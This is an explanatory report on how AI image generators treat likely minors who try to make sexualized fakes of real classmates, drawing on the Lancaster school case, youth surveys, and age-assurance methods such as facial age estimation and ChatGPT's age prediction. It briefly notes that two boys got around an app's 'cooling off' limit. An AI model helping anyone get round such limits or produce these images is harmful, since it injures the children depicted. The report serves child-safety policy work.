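# How image generators should handle likely minors who try to make sexualized images of real peers

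## What happens when a student makes a fake sexual image of a classmate

An image generator is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description or alters a picture the user uploads. Students have used these systems to turn ordinary photos of classmates into fake nudes and other sexual images. A company that builds or runs an image generator has to keep it from producing such pictures and decide how to treat the person who asked for one, who may be as young as the girl in the photo. Likely minors are users whom the available signals suggest, but don't prove, are under 18. Their peers are the children in the photos, who may be classmates, friends or former partners. Sexualized images include clothed but suggestive pictures as well as nudes, and the law may cover only some of them.

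### The Lancaster case

A case at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, is unusually well documented, partly because the public could attend juvenile hearings, which are normally closed. Two boys, 14 at the time, made about 350 sexual images showing at least 59 girls under 18. The families' civil complaint gives those numbers, and the boys admitted to them in March 2026, as Scolforo reported in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (2026). When the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office announced charges in December 2024, it counted 347 images and videos in the records of Discord, a messaging platform. It identified 60 victims, of whom one was an adult and 48 were students at the school.

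The case came to light in November 2023, when one of the boys posted an altered picture in the wrong Discord chat room. A fellow student saw it, deleted it and removed him from the room. That month someone sent an anonymous tip through Safe2Say Something, Pennsylvania's school safety tip line, naming a student rumored to have AI-altered nudes of others. The head of school later told police that the suspect had denied it, according to court records described in Fortune (2024). The District Attorney's Office found that the school did not notify police or the state's child-abuse hotline at the time. The criminal investigation began only after parents went to the police in May 2024.

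Both boys admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, along with conspiracy and a misdemeanor, and the judge adjudicated them delinquent, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). The complaint says they "pleaded guilty" in March 2026, but juvenile court doesn't use that term. The felony was manufacturing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the preferred term for what US statutes call child pornography. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a wider term that covers real or fake intimate pictures of people of any age, made or shared without their consent. Each boy received six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, and the court ordered $12,000 in restitution for the victims' counseling, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile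 Court Ordered to Serve Probation*.

Parents and daughters then sued the school and several unnamed AI companies in federal court in June 2026, as Varona reported in *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarizes a second amended complaint of November 23, brought by 13 students and 18 parents. They allege that after the tip the school did little more than interview the accused boy, that nobody examined a device or warned the parents of possible victims, and that the boys kept making images until at least May 2024.

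The school denies that it failed in any duty. It argues in its motion to dismiss that the tip had already reached law enforcement, because Safe2Say tips go to the state Attorney General's Office (WHP 580, *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit*, 2026). The school also says it investigated and sent that office its findings in December 2023. The district attorney had sided with the school in 2024 on the narrower question of criminal liability, because Pennsylvania's definition of child abuse exempted harm by one child to another and staff therefore had no legal duty to call the hotline.

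The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that the AI platforms lacked adequate age verification, content moderation and reporting of CSAM. They do not yet know which platforms the boys used. Until they do, the case cannot show which safeguards failed, or whether the platforms had any.

### From the photo to the finished picture

The boys started with harmless pictures, which authorities said came from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats. Social platforms can limit who sees or saves a teenager's pictures, schools can choose what they publish, and parents can help a child lock down an account. These measures do little against a classmate, who is usually among the people the girl meant to share with, such as someone on a private FaceTime call.

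What the boy does with the photo next depends on how image generators work. In text-to-image generation, the user types a description and the model makes a picture to fit it, typically by starting with random noise and refining it step by step. The model relies on patterns learned from an enormous collection of captioned pictures. A film star may appear in that collection thousands of times, so her name can be enough to produce her likeness. The model has no face to match to a ninth-grader's name, so it draws an invented girl. That picture may still be illegal, but nobody at school will recognize the ninth-grader in it.

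A photo editing model doesn't need to know who the classmate is, because her likeness comes from the picture the user uploads. The model keeps part of that picture, perhaps the face, hair and background, and generates the rest to match. Pennsylvania prosecutors call the result a "morphed" image, one that combines a child's picture with an adult or virtual image showing nudity or sexual activity.

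A list of forbidden celebrity names, then, is useless for protecting a private person, and the natural place to check is the upload. But a filter that looks only for illegal pictures will let a yearbook portrait through, because the portrait itself is legal. The system can recognize the problem only if it considers the photo and the requested change together.

Reports to the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), offer some evidence that uploads matter. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of AI-related reports in 2025 at more than 400,000. About half lacked the detail to tell how the user had used AI. Of the roughly 197,000 others, about nine in ten involved a user giving the system a file to work on. This is weak evidence about students, because most of those files were already CSAM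 rather than ordinary photos such as yearbook portraits, and the counts do not separate teenagers from adults.

Who can stop the picture at this point depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, so the company can check the request, the photo and the finished picture before the user gets anything. If an app operator rents access to another firm's hosted model, both firms can make these checks. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. When it runs on a private computer, the developer can't see how it is used, so the developer has to build in any safeguards before release. The operator of a nudify app may be able to see uploads as well as any other host can, but the app exists to turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes.

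The Lancaster prosecutors said only that the boys used "an artificial intelligence application". One boy said the app required a "cooling off" period before it would alter more pictures, a limit the two of them got around. The operator was able to count the pictures, which suggests that it could also have checked them.

General-purpose tools face similar accusations. Three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's xAI in March 2026, alleging that someone who knew one of them had used the company's image tools to turn real photos, including a homecoming picture and a yearbook portrait, into sexual ones. Other AI companies prohibit their generators from making any sexually explicit content, even of adults (Fortune, 2026). The suit has since grown to include Stability AI, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Stability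 AI is best known for Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models, so the defendants now include makers of both hosted and open-weight tools.

App stores and parents can intervene even earlier, when a teenager obtains the tool. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* recounts that a freshman at Radnor High School, also in Pennsylvania, spent $250 on a subscription to an app from Apple's App Store and allegedly used it to put five classmates' faces onto nude bodies. The store could have refused to carry the app. His parents took his phone away, but he told friends, typing on a school-issued device, that he had confessed only to spending the money.

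### Saving, sharing and discovery

Once the picture is saved to a phone, the developer and the app operator can no longer delete it. They may still have a record of the request, which is useful if they later learn what happened. Parents and police are better placed to find the saved copy, but parents seldom have a reason to look and police need grounds to search. In Lancaster, investigators obtained a search warrant for an iPhone linked to a 15-year-old.

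When a student shares the images online, a social platform becomes involved. The Lancaster boys mostly exchanged their pictures in a private two-person Discord chat, and since both wanted the pictures, neither had a reason to report them. Discord could have detected the images itself or waited for someone outside the chat to learn of them. Wider sharing gives platforms more chances to find the images, but it also does more harm. In the Tennessee case, police found that the suspect had uploaded his images to several platforms and traded them for sexual images of other minors. Removal tools help mainly after the girl knows the images exist. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets her anonymously ask participating platforms to remove an image, and the federal Take It Down Act gives sites 48 hours to remove one after a victim notifies them.

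That knowledge tends to come from other students. The Lancaster record includes a misdirected message, a classmate who saw it and an anonymous tip, but no alert from any company that handled the pictures. A mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse*, 2024) that she found out when she picked up her crying daughter from school. She told the principal that she would call the police if the school would not.

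Schools are often the first institution to learn of the images and the least sure of what they may do. In Pennsylvania's Council Rock district, parents of targeted girls said that administrators took five days to contact the police and never told the community, even after prosecutors had charged two boys. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that schools there and elsewhere say they have no role in criminal investigations and little power over what students do off campus. Delay gives a student who still has the tool time to make more images. The Lancaster families say the boys there had about six more months after the first tip.

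### Why a fake harms the girl it shows

A fake sexual image of a girl causes much of the same injury as a photograph of sexual abuse. The two still differ, because the photograph records a crime that someone has already committed against a child, whereas nobody touched the girl to make the fake.

Detectives had to ask the Lancaster girls to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures, and the girls told the court how shocking that was. The mother who spoke to the Inquirer said that the images looked "very real, very much like her body", and that a stranger could take them for photographs. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, said in Hollingsworth's *AP report* (2026) that victims shut down because they see no way to prove that a convincing picture is false. He added that a rumor or a nasty text is different from an image that keeps resurfacing. Lancaster victims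 told the Attorney General's Office that they felt helpless and never knew when the pictures might appear again.

A classmate can cause harm that a stranger could not, because he is part of the victim's daily life. One girl told the judge that a defendant had offered "fake empathy" while girls confided in him about their pain, before anyone knew of his part in it. Another said that all her friends had changed schools and that she needed trauma therapy to walk around her own neighborhood. Adults can make matters worse. At a Louisiana middle school, a girl who appeared in AI-generated nudes started a fight with the boy she accused of making them, and the school expelled her before the authorities charged two boys.

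Offenders can also use a fake nude for blackmail, just as they would a real one. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a naked picture and the offender generated one, then used it to demand more.

These are mostly accounts from victims, parents and people who support them, so we cannot tell from them how often the harm is severe or how long it lasts. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the misuse of AI for intimate imagery is well documented, but systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. The Lancaster case suggests that an image can do harm without circulating widely, so a safeguard that acts only when an image spreads can come too late. The boys there kept most of the pictures between themselves, but dozens of girls and their families still came to court or sent statements about what the discovery had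 done to them.

### What the user's age changes

The girl's injury is the same whether a classmate or a 40-year-old man asked for the picture. The image is prohibited in both cases, so the refusal does not depend on the user's age. Age can help a little in judging whether the person pictured is a child, because a 14-year-old's photos of friends mostly show other 14-year-olds. It matters mainly for escalation, which is what the company does beyond refusing: what it tells the user, whether a person reviews the account, whether it notifies a parent, and whether it reports the incident to an authority.

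In Lancaster, the judge told the boys that as adults they would probably have been headed for state prison. As juveniles they got probation, and the court can expunge the case after two years if they stay out of trouble. A company has to make a similar but cruder judgment, from a few signals and without a hearing. If it treats every attempt as the work of an adult predator, it may trigger a felony investigation of a child who has not yet made a picture. If it only refuses the request, the boy can use the same photo in another tool, and neither the girl nor any adult who could protect her will know that he tried.

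## How many minors do this, and with what tools

Three surveys of young Americans put the share who have made sexual images with AI at 2%, 8% and 55%. The researchers asked about different things, and none of these figures is the share of teenagers who have made a fake nude of a classmate.

### Three surveys and their answers

The 8% comes from *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), for which the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025. Among boys, 11% said they had made such content, compared with 4% of girls. In total, 18% of teenagers said they had made it or knew someone who had. Of these 231 teenagers, 63% said the images showed themselves or people they knew.

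Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse online, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Of these, 24 (2%) said they had used technology to make a "deepfake nude" of someone else, which is Thorn's term for a fake that puts a real person in a sexually explicit or suggestive situation. Another question found that 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and the share was the same among those under 18. One would expect more victims than makers if one maker often targets several people, as the Lancaster boys did.

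*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a January 2025 survey of 557 teenagers aged 13 to 17. In it, 55% said they had used a nudify tool at least once to make a naked image of themselves, which is an outlier among survey estimates. In the same survey, 36% said someone had made a naked AI image of them without their consent.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted as making an image | Had made one | Said they were depicted |
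|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 aged 13–17, late 2025 | Any AI sexual content, including fictional people | 8% | About 5% had seen one of themselves, whoever made it |
| Thorn | 1,200 aged 13–20, autumn 2024 | A deepfake nude of another real person | 2% | 6% |
| Steel | 557 aged 13–17, January 2025 | A naked image of oneself, made with a nudify tool | 55% | 36%, without consent |

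### Why the answers differ

Chance alone cannot explain the gap between 2% and 8%. With samples of this size, random error would move the 2% figure by less than one percentage point and the 8% figure by about one and a half.

Different wording explains much of the gap between Common Sense Media's 8% and Thorn's 2%. Common Sense Media's definition of AI sexual content included people in revealing clothes or suggestive poses, and the person shown did not have to be real. A boy who made a suggestive picture of a video game character would count toward the 8%, as would a girl who altered a photo of herself. Neither would count toward Thorn's 2%, because Thorn asked only about images of other real people.

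In the group of 231, 36% said the images showed peers, friends or other people they knew, 27% said current or former partners, and 22% said themselves. Respondents could choose several answers. If the makers' own images followed the same pattern, roughly 3% to 5% of all teenagers would have made one of somebody else they knew, which is much closer to Thorn's figure. They may not have, because the question covered what "you or others" had made, and several teenagers may have been describing one boy's images.

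Thorn's respondents were also older on average, which could have raised or lowered the share who reported making such an image. A 19-year-old has had more years in which to make one than a 14-year-old, but had fewer school years with these tools easily available.

The tools became easier to use in the roughly one year between the surveys, but reports from victims show no sharp rise. In another Thorn survey, run in 2025, 4% of teenagers said someone had made a deepfake nude of them (Vilcarino, 2026, *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*). The difference between 6% and 4% is too small to show a decline, but it doesn't support the idea that the practice quadrupled in a year.

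Teenagers also had good reason to lie in Common Sense Media's survey about something that may be a felony. The survey firm recruited them through their parents, who gave consent and then handed over their own devices for the teenagers to answer on. *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, by Fowler, reports that Supreet Mann, who led the research, thinks the results may understate the behavior. Teenagers in the follow-up focus groups said that the numbers matched what they saw among their peers or seemed low, though only ten took part.

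An earlier Thorn survey found a similar gap for real photographs. Almost one in four teenagers had received or seen a nude of a peer without that person's knowledge, but only 7% of those surveyed admitted to sharing one, according to The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024). Some who had shared one probably didn't admit it, but there would be a gap even if everyone answered honestly, because one person can send a picture to thirty others.

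False answers can also push a figure up, especially when the behavior is rare. If one in every hundred of Thorn's respondents had said yes as a joke or by careless clicking, those answers would account for half of the 2%.

This is a particular worry with Steel's survey. Parents could read the questions before deciding, and only 967 of 9,098 agreed to let their child take part, so those families may be unusual. Of the 936 young people who started the survey, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17, even though the panel company had found them through their parents. Steel excluded them, along with people who rushed or failed an attention check, but so many wrong ages cast some doubt on the remaining answers. The answer scale also had one option for "never" and four for different frequencies, so a respondent who picked at random had an 80% chance of being counted as a maker. I would not base any design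 decisions on the 55% figure.

Even the lower figures don't measure how many minors attack classmates. About a third of the 24 makers in Thorn's survey said they had made an image of a minor, which is about nine people, or less than 1% of the sample. Some of the nine may have been adults, and the minors they depicted may not have been classmates. The 8% figure includes images of fictional characters, celebrities and the makers themselves, and perhaps images that a partner agreed to. The true rate of attacks could still be higher than Thorn's answers suggest, because people with the most to hide are the least likely to report what they did.

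### What schools and reporters hear about

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, asks students what they have heard about at school, which is easier to answer than a question about themselves. In CDT (2024), 15% of students said they had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school during the 2023–24 school year. CDT's next survey, *Hand in Hand*, polled 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 in the summer of 2025, and Common Sense Media reports the equivalent figure as 12%.

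These percentages measure how many students have heard of a case, not how many have made a picture. If one boy in a school of 1,000 makes a picture and everyone hears of it, all 1,000 students can truthfully say yes, but if he keeps it to himself, his classmates can't report it. The person in the picture may also be a teacher, a coach or a student's parent. Still, if about one in eight high school students has heard of a case, the incidents in the news are not isolated.

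Press reports give the smallest count. *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* presents Indicator and WIRED's map of 88 school incidents in 28 countries. The total of more than 640 children is a minimum, because many of the reports do not give the number of students affected. The map also covers only girls and young women, whereas one in ten of the younger teenage boys in Thorn's survey said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

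A reporter can write about a case only after someone finds the picture and tells an adult, and that adult takes it further. In Thorn's survey, 27% of makers said they had never shown their images to anyone. Among teenagers who knew they were victims, 48% had told a parent or another trusted relative, while 72% of teenagers who had not had this experience expected that they would tell one. Indicator also cites a UNICEF estimate of as many as 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes in 11 countries. That figure isn't limited to schools, so the gap between it and 640 doesn't measure how many school cases the press has missed.

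School staff could in principle supply better numbers, but many know little about the risk of deepfakes, according to new EdWeek Research Center survey data reported by Banerji (2026) in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* drew on interviews with 52 people, including educators, police officers, platform staff and victims. It concluded that the prevalence of nudify app use among students was unclear and that schools were generally not talking to students about it.

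### How young makers find the tools

Young people who make these images mostly find the tools in ordinary places. Of the 24 in Thorn's sample, 71% had learned of the tools they used through social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% through a link they were sent. Seventy percent had downloaded an app from their device's app store, while 30% had not needed to download anything. Because the sample is so small, the true figure for app stores could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 85%. Still, the answers show that a teenager can get such a tool without technical skill or access to hidden sites.

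Some minors don't have to search for these tools because they are advertised. Indicator found Meta running ads for a tool that promised to turn a picture of a woman into a nude video, although Indicator had already flagged the tool to readers several times. A 17-year-old boy told Common Sense Media's researchers that there were "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over". Another boy, 16, assumed the tools would ask for less proof of identity than other websites do.

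Only some of the tools exist to make nudes. The people who told Thorn they had made such images named apps that advertise AI image generation, but also Photoshop and Canva, which people mostly use for ordinary editing and design. Some named Snapchat or pornography sites. Thorn took this to mean that they were describing the whole process, from finding a photo to passing on the result, so we can't tell from their answers how often a general-purpose generator made the image.

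Steel asked about the two kinds of tool separately, and teenagers reported significantly more contact with images from nudify tools than with naked images from general AI generators. "Contact" here includes making, sharing and receiving images, and the survey's sample is doubtful. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because a nudify app needs only a photo and does not refuse, whereas a general-purpose generator may take repeated attempts.

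The better-documented school cases also involved dedicated nudify tools. Boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudify app on photos of more than 30 girls in 2023, according to Common Sense Media. Fowler recounts that boys in Iowa used an "undressing" website to target roughly 50 classmates. But the lawsuit against xAI over its image tools suggests that general-purpose tools shouldn't be ignored. A teenager may also try the generator already on his phone first and look for a nudify app only after it refuses.

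### Why they do it, and what they think it does

Young people who told Thorn they had made such images gave sexual curiosity, pleasure, revenge and pressure from friends as their reasons. A 15-year-old boy wanted "just to see what it would look like". Another, aged 14, said he was taking revenge on someone who had bullied him.

Debby Herbenick, an Indiana University professor who advised on the Common Sense Media study, sees the same mixture in older research on teenage sexting, which found flirtation and curiosity alongside bullying and harassment. She also told Fowler that the difference between boys and girls fits what researchers know about sexual harassment in schools. A boy can be curious about a girl's body and still be harassing her, and his motive doesn't protect her if a friend takes a screenshot.

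In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people said that deepfake nudes hurt the person shown. The other 16% said that the images did no harm or that it depended on the situation. Their most common reason for seeing no harm was that the picture is fake. A 16-year-old girl argued that the panic would end "as soon as everyone knows it's a deepfake". But the Lancaster girls knew that their pictures were fake and suffered anyway.

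Thorn asked the doubters what would make them more likely to see harm. The most common answer, at 40%, was viewers believing the picture was real. About a third said it would matter if nobody could remove the picture from the internet, and 29% said the same about someone sharing it. Many of them seem to think the harm comes from what happens after the picture is made. A boy who thinks this way may see no problem in making one and keeping it to himself.

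In Thorn's survey, 19% of respondents thought it was legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another person, and the share was the same whether that person was a child or an adult. Others thought it depended on the situation. The 19% figure covers all respondents, who were aged 13 to 20, so the share among younger teenagers may differ.

Common Sense Media found that 82% of teenagers who had seen AI sexual content said that making it of someone without permission should be illegal. Girls were more likely than boys to agree strongly, 72% against 57%. Teenagers who hold this view may still believe that no such law exists yet. Among those who had seen AI sexual content, 23% agreed that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

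Neither survey shows whether ignorance causes the behavior. The published figures on harm and legality cover young people in general rather than the few who have made an image, and some of those few surely know it is wrong. Indicator describes boys in the school cases who seemed unaware of the harm they could cause, but that impression comes from press coverage, and a boy who has just been caught has an obvious reason to seem unaware.

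Few minors who make these images are likely to have discussed them with an adult. Only 20% of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey had ever talked about AI sexual content with a trusted adult, compared with 64% who had talked about the risks of sharing personal photos. The usual warning about sharing their own photos does little to prepare a boy who has a girl's photo and a tool that can turn it into a nude image. Some young people may first learn why this is wrong, and that it can be a crime, from the message they see when an image generator refuses their request.

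### What this means for the design of safeguards

Even if the 8% figure is accurate, more than nine in ten teenagers have never made AI sexual content of any kind. A company that barred all likely minors from editing photos of people would mostly block harmless edits, such as making a birthday card or adding a funny hat. Blocking only sexual edits to photos of real children would still allow these.

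For a curious or uninformed teenager, a firm refusal at the first attempt may be enough, particularly if it comes with a plain explanation that a fake picture of a real person hurts her and can be a crime. Steel found that most of the use teenagers reported was occasional rather than regular, which suggests that many have not formed a habit. A boy whose friends are egging him on may already know that it is wrong, but a refusal gives him an excuse to stop, because he can tell them that the app won't do it. These are inferences from what young people say about their motives and beliefs. None of these surveys tested whether a refusal or a warning changes what a teenager does next.

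Others will not stop. The Lancaster boys got around their app's limit, and the Radnor freshman paid for a subscription. A polite explanation is unlikely to deter someone like that, and if the company treats each request as his first, he can keep trying until something works. The company therefore needs to record repeated attempts and respond more strongly as they accumulate.

The company cannot tell from a single request whether a user is experimenting or targeting someone. A curious 15-year-old and a 14-year-old who wants revenge could upload the same kind of photo and ask for the same change, so the company has to block both before it knows anything about their motives. What a user does after the refusal is better evidence of motive.

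## Estimating whether the user is a minor

When an image generator refuses a request to undress a classmate, the company that runs it usually has no proof of the user's age. Methods of determining age are called age assurance, and they range from asking for a birth date to checking a passport. The more reliable methods tend to require more personal information.

### Birth dates and age prediction

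The cheapest method is to ask for a birth date at sign-up. The company gets an exact age and learns little else about the user, but it has to rely on the user's answer. A 14-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to claim to be 18, while few adults gain anything by claiming to be 14. A company can therefore usually believe a user who says he is under 18, but should give much less weight to a claim to be older. It can't easily measure how many users lie, because it would need to know their true ages.

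An age-prediction model estimates whether a user is under 18 from data the company already holds, such as when the user is active and what they ask about. Users don't have to do anything, but the company profiles all of them, including adults, for as long as they keep their accounts. The method is also less reliable for new accounts, which have little history, and for accounts that a family shares. It may mistake a teacher who spends her evenings on ninth-grade algebra for a ninth-grader. When YouTube introduced age prediction, it wrongly caught "countless accounts owned by adults", according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026).

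A service that people talk to can also estimate age from their voices. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026) tested three AI models on recordings of children under 13. The models put the child's age over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers. Some of the worst errors had little to do with the models themselves. One model estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties because other software had encoded the recordings twice. Another model's replacement refused nearly every question about age. Stewart and colleagues conclude that a company should test the whole chain from input to decision, because a good model doesn't protect children if the system around it is faulty.

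### Facial age estimation near 18

Facial age estimation software uses a photo to estimate a person's age in years or whether they are over a given age. It doesn't need to identify the person or store the photo. The best public evidence on its accuracy comes from a continuing test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which NIST has updated repeatedly.

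In the August 2025 update, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 years for the worst, using photos taken in immigration offices. Many algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings. For example, the error of the latest entry from Yoti, a British age-check company, rose from 3.3 years on the office photos to 4.3 on the webcam pictures. A selfie that a teenager takes at home is probably more like the webcam pictures.

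With errors of this size, a system that accepts everyone who looks 18 will accept many 17-year-olds. Operators can instead use a policy called Challenge-25, under which the system accepts people it estimates to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for further proof. The table gives results from Hanaoka and colleagues for six of the algorithms. Every column except the last shows the share of minors whom the software wrongly accepted.

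| Developer | Age 14, bar at 25 | Age 17, bar at 25 | Age 17, bar at 28 | Girls of 17 born in East Africa, bar at 25 | Boys of 17 born in Eastern Europe, bar at 25 | Adults asked for further proof, bar at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 3% | 0% | 14% |
| Regula | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 7% | 0% | 13% |
| Innovatrics | 0.7% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 17% | 0% | 12% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 11% | 0.6% | 9% |
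| Daon | 3.1% | 14.3% | 5.2% | 21% | 3% | 12% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 52.2% | 26.3% | 39% | 44% | 5% |

Error rates vary widely between suppliers. Idemia's software estimated that about one in fifty 17-year-olds were 25 or older, while Hangzhuo AIlu's did so for more than half. Error rates can also differ widely between groups, even when the average is low. Innovatrics' software made this error with about one in six 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and almost no 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and the figures for single groups are uncertain by several percentage points. Most of the algorithms made fewer of these errors with boys than with girls, which helps a little here because boys make most of the images.

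With a threshold of 25, some adults would need to provide more proof of age even if the estimator were perfect. NIST gave every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, and seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so this would affect about 13% of adults. The share would be much larger on a service popular with college students.

Average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were both shrinking among the newest algorithms in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The lowest Challenge-25 error in that update was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. In February, a new algorithm from ROC had cut the average error for South Asian women to 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

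All these results come from photos that officials took of people who weren't trying to look older. NIST did not test disguises, cosmetics or live sessions in which someone can try again. A 16-year-old who wants to pass as an adult will probably succeed more often than the table suggests.

### Identity documents and signals from the phone

A passport or driver's license gives the company a date of birth, and a selfie can confirm that the document belongs to the user. If the document is genuine and the match is correct, the company knows the user's exact age, even if they turned 18 yesterday. This is also the most intrusive method, because it links a real name to an account and perhaps to everything the user has asked for. It fails when someone presents another person's document and the check misses it. Adults without identification can't use it.

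App stores offer a less intrusive way to check age. The store or the phone's operating system establishes the user's age group once and passes it to each app. A Texas law, SB 2420, has required this since June 4, 2026. People in Texas who create an Apple account must confirm whether they are 18 or older, and minors must join a family group in which a parent approves every download (MacRumors, *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas*, 2026). The app then receives one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. It doesn't receive a birth date or a copy of an identity document (Mobile ID World, *Apple Applies Texas Age-Assurance Rules to New Apple Accounts*). Google has a similar tool for Android, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* describes as a beta version.

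The age bracket can't be more accurate than the check behind it, and these accounts of the laws don't give an error rate for Apple's or Google's check. The signal also has gaps. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the Texas rules don't cover existing Apple accounts on older versions of the operating system. A child using a parent's tablet may be classed as an adult, and a generator that runs on a website may never receive a signal meant for apps.

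Even so, the signal will be hard for developers to ignore. Bloomberg Government's *States Use App Store Controls to Keep Online Content From Minors* explains that under California's version of the law, which takes effect in 2027, a developer that receives an age signal counts as actually knowing the user's age range. A company that has received the "13 to 15" bracket therefore can't later claim it didn't know the user was a child.

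### How ChatGPT sorts its users

OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can make and edit images, combines several of these methods. Users who give an age between 13 and 17 go straight into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter defaults that began in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A prediction model estimates which other users are minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists its signals as the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about.

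If OpenAI's model estimates that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to the teen version. The user keeps the account and gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. OpenAI says it chooses the teen version when it isn't confident about a user's age. It had already announced this policy when Fortune (2025) asked how it would keep children away from adult material.

An adult who is placed in the teen version can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. It deletes them within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. That is a reasonable concession to privacy, but it can make a mistake permanent, because age prediction can no longer flag a 17-year-old whom the selfie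 check misclassified as an adult.

The teen version still makes images. One of its welcome screens has the text "Create images worth sharing", and a parent with a linked account can manage image generation, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI has also added a reminder for teenagers to be careful before they upload private or sensitive pictures. The company illustrates it with a photo of handwritten math notes, so it seems meant to protect the teenager who uploads the picture rather than a classmate who appears in it.

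OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect" but publishes no error rates. The best available figure is that the system was classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time in early 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The technology site The Decoder cites this rate alongside an estimate of 100 million underage users a week. If that rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors would be in the adult version.

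We can't judge the system by the 12% alone, because OpenAI could cut it to zero by treating everyone as a child. We would also need the share of adults whom the system flags. Nobody outside the company knows that share, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck with teen settings. OpenAI also hasn't published how long the system takes to identify a minor, or whether it identifies 17-year-olds as reliably as 13-year-olds. The new under-18 tests in its published safety documents measure how its models respond to teenagers, not how well the system identifies them.

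Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes an outside test that gives some reason for concern. Over a week in 2026, testers at Common Sense Media used accounts registered to adults to send ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts hinting that they were teenagers. They mentioned locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

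The test used only a handful of accounts run by adults, so it can't establish an error rate, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that it did not cover image generation. But the result looks like the sort of failure Stewart and colleagues warned about. The chatbot could read the user's age, but that information either never reached the part of the system that sorts accounts or had too little effect there.

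### Other image services

Google's Gemini and Meta AI also generate images, and both companies have accounts they could use to help estimate a user's age. Google offers one version of Gemini for children under 13 and another with protections for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both versions "High Risk" and found that they looked like the adult product with some safety features added.

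Meta AI is open to users from the age of 13, both as its own app and inside Meta's other platforms, according to Common Sense Media (2025). On Instagram, Meta puts users into restricted teen accounts if they say they are minors or if Meta identifies them as minors. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as similar. Meta probably has better evidence of age than OpenAI does, because a 15-year-old's Instagram friends are mostly other 15-year-olds, and someone who uses only a chatbot gives the company no list of friends.

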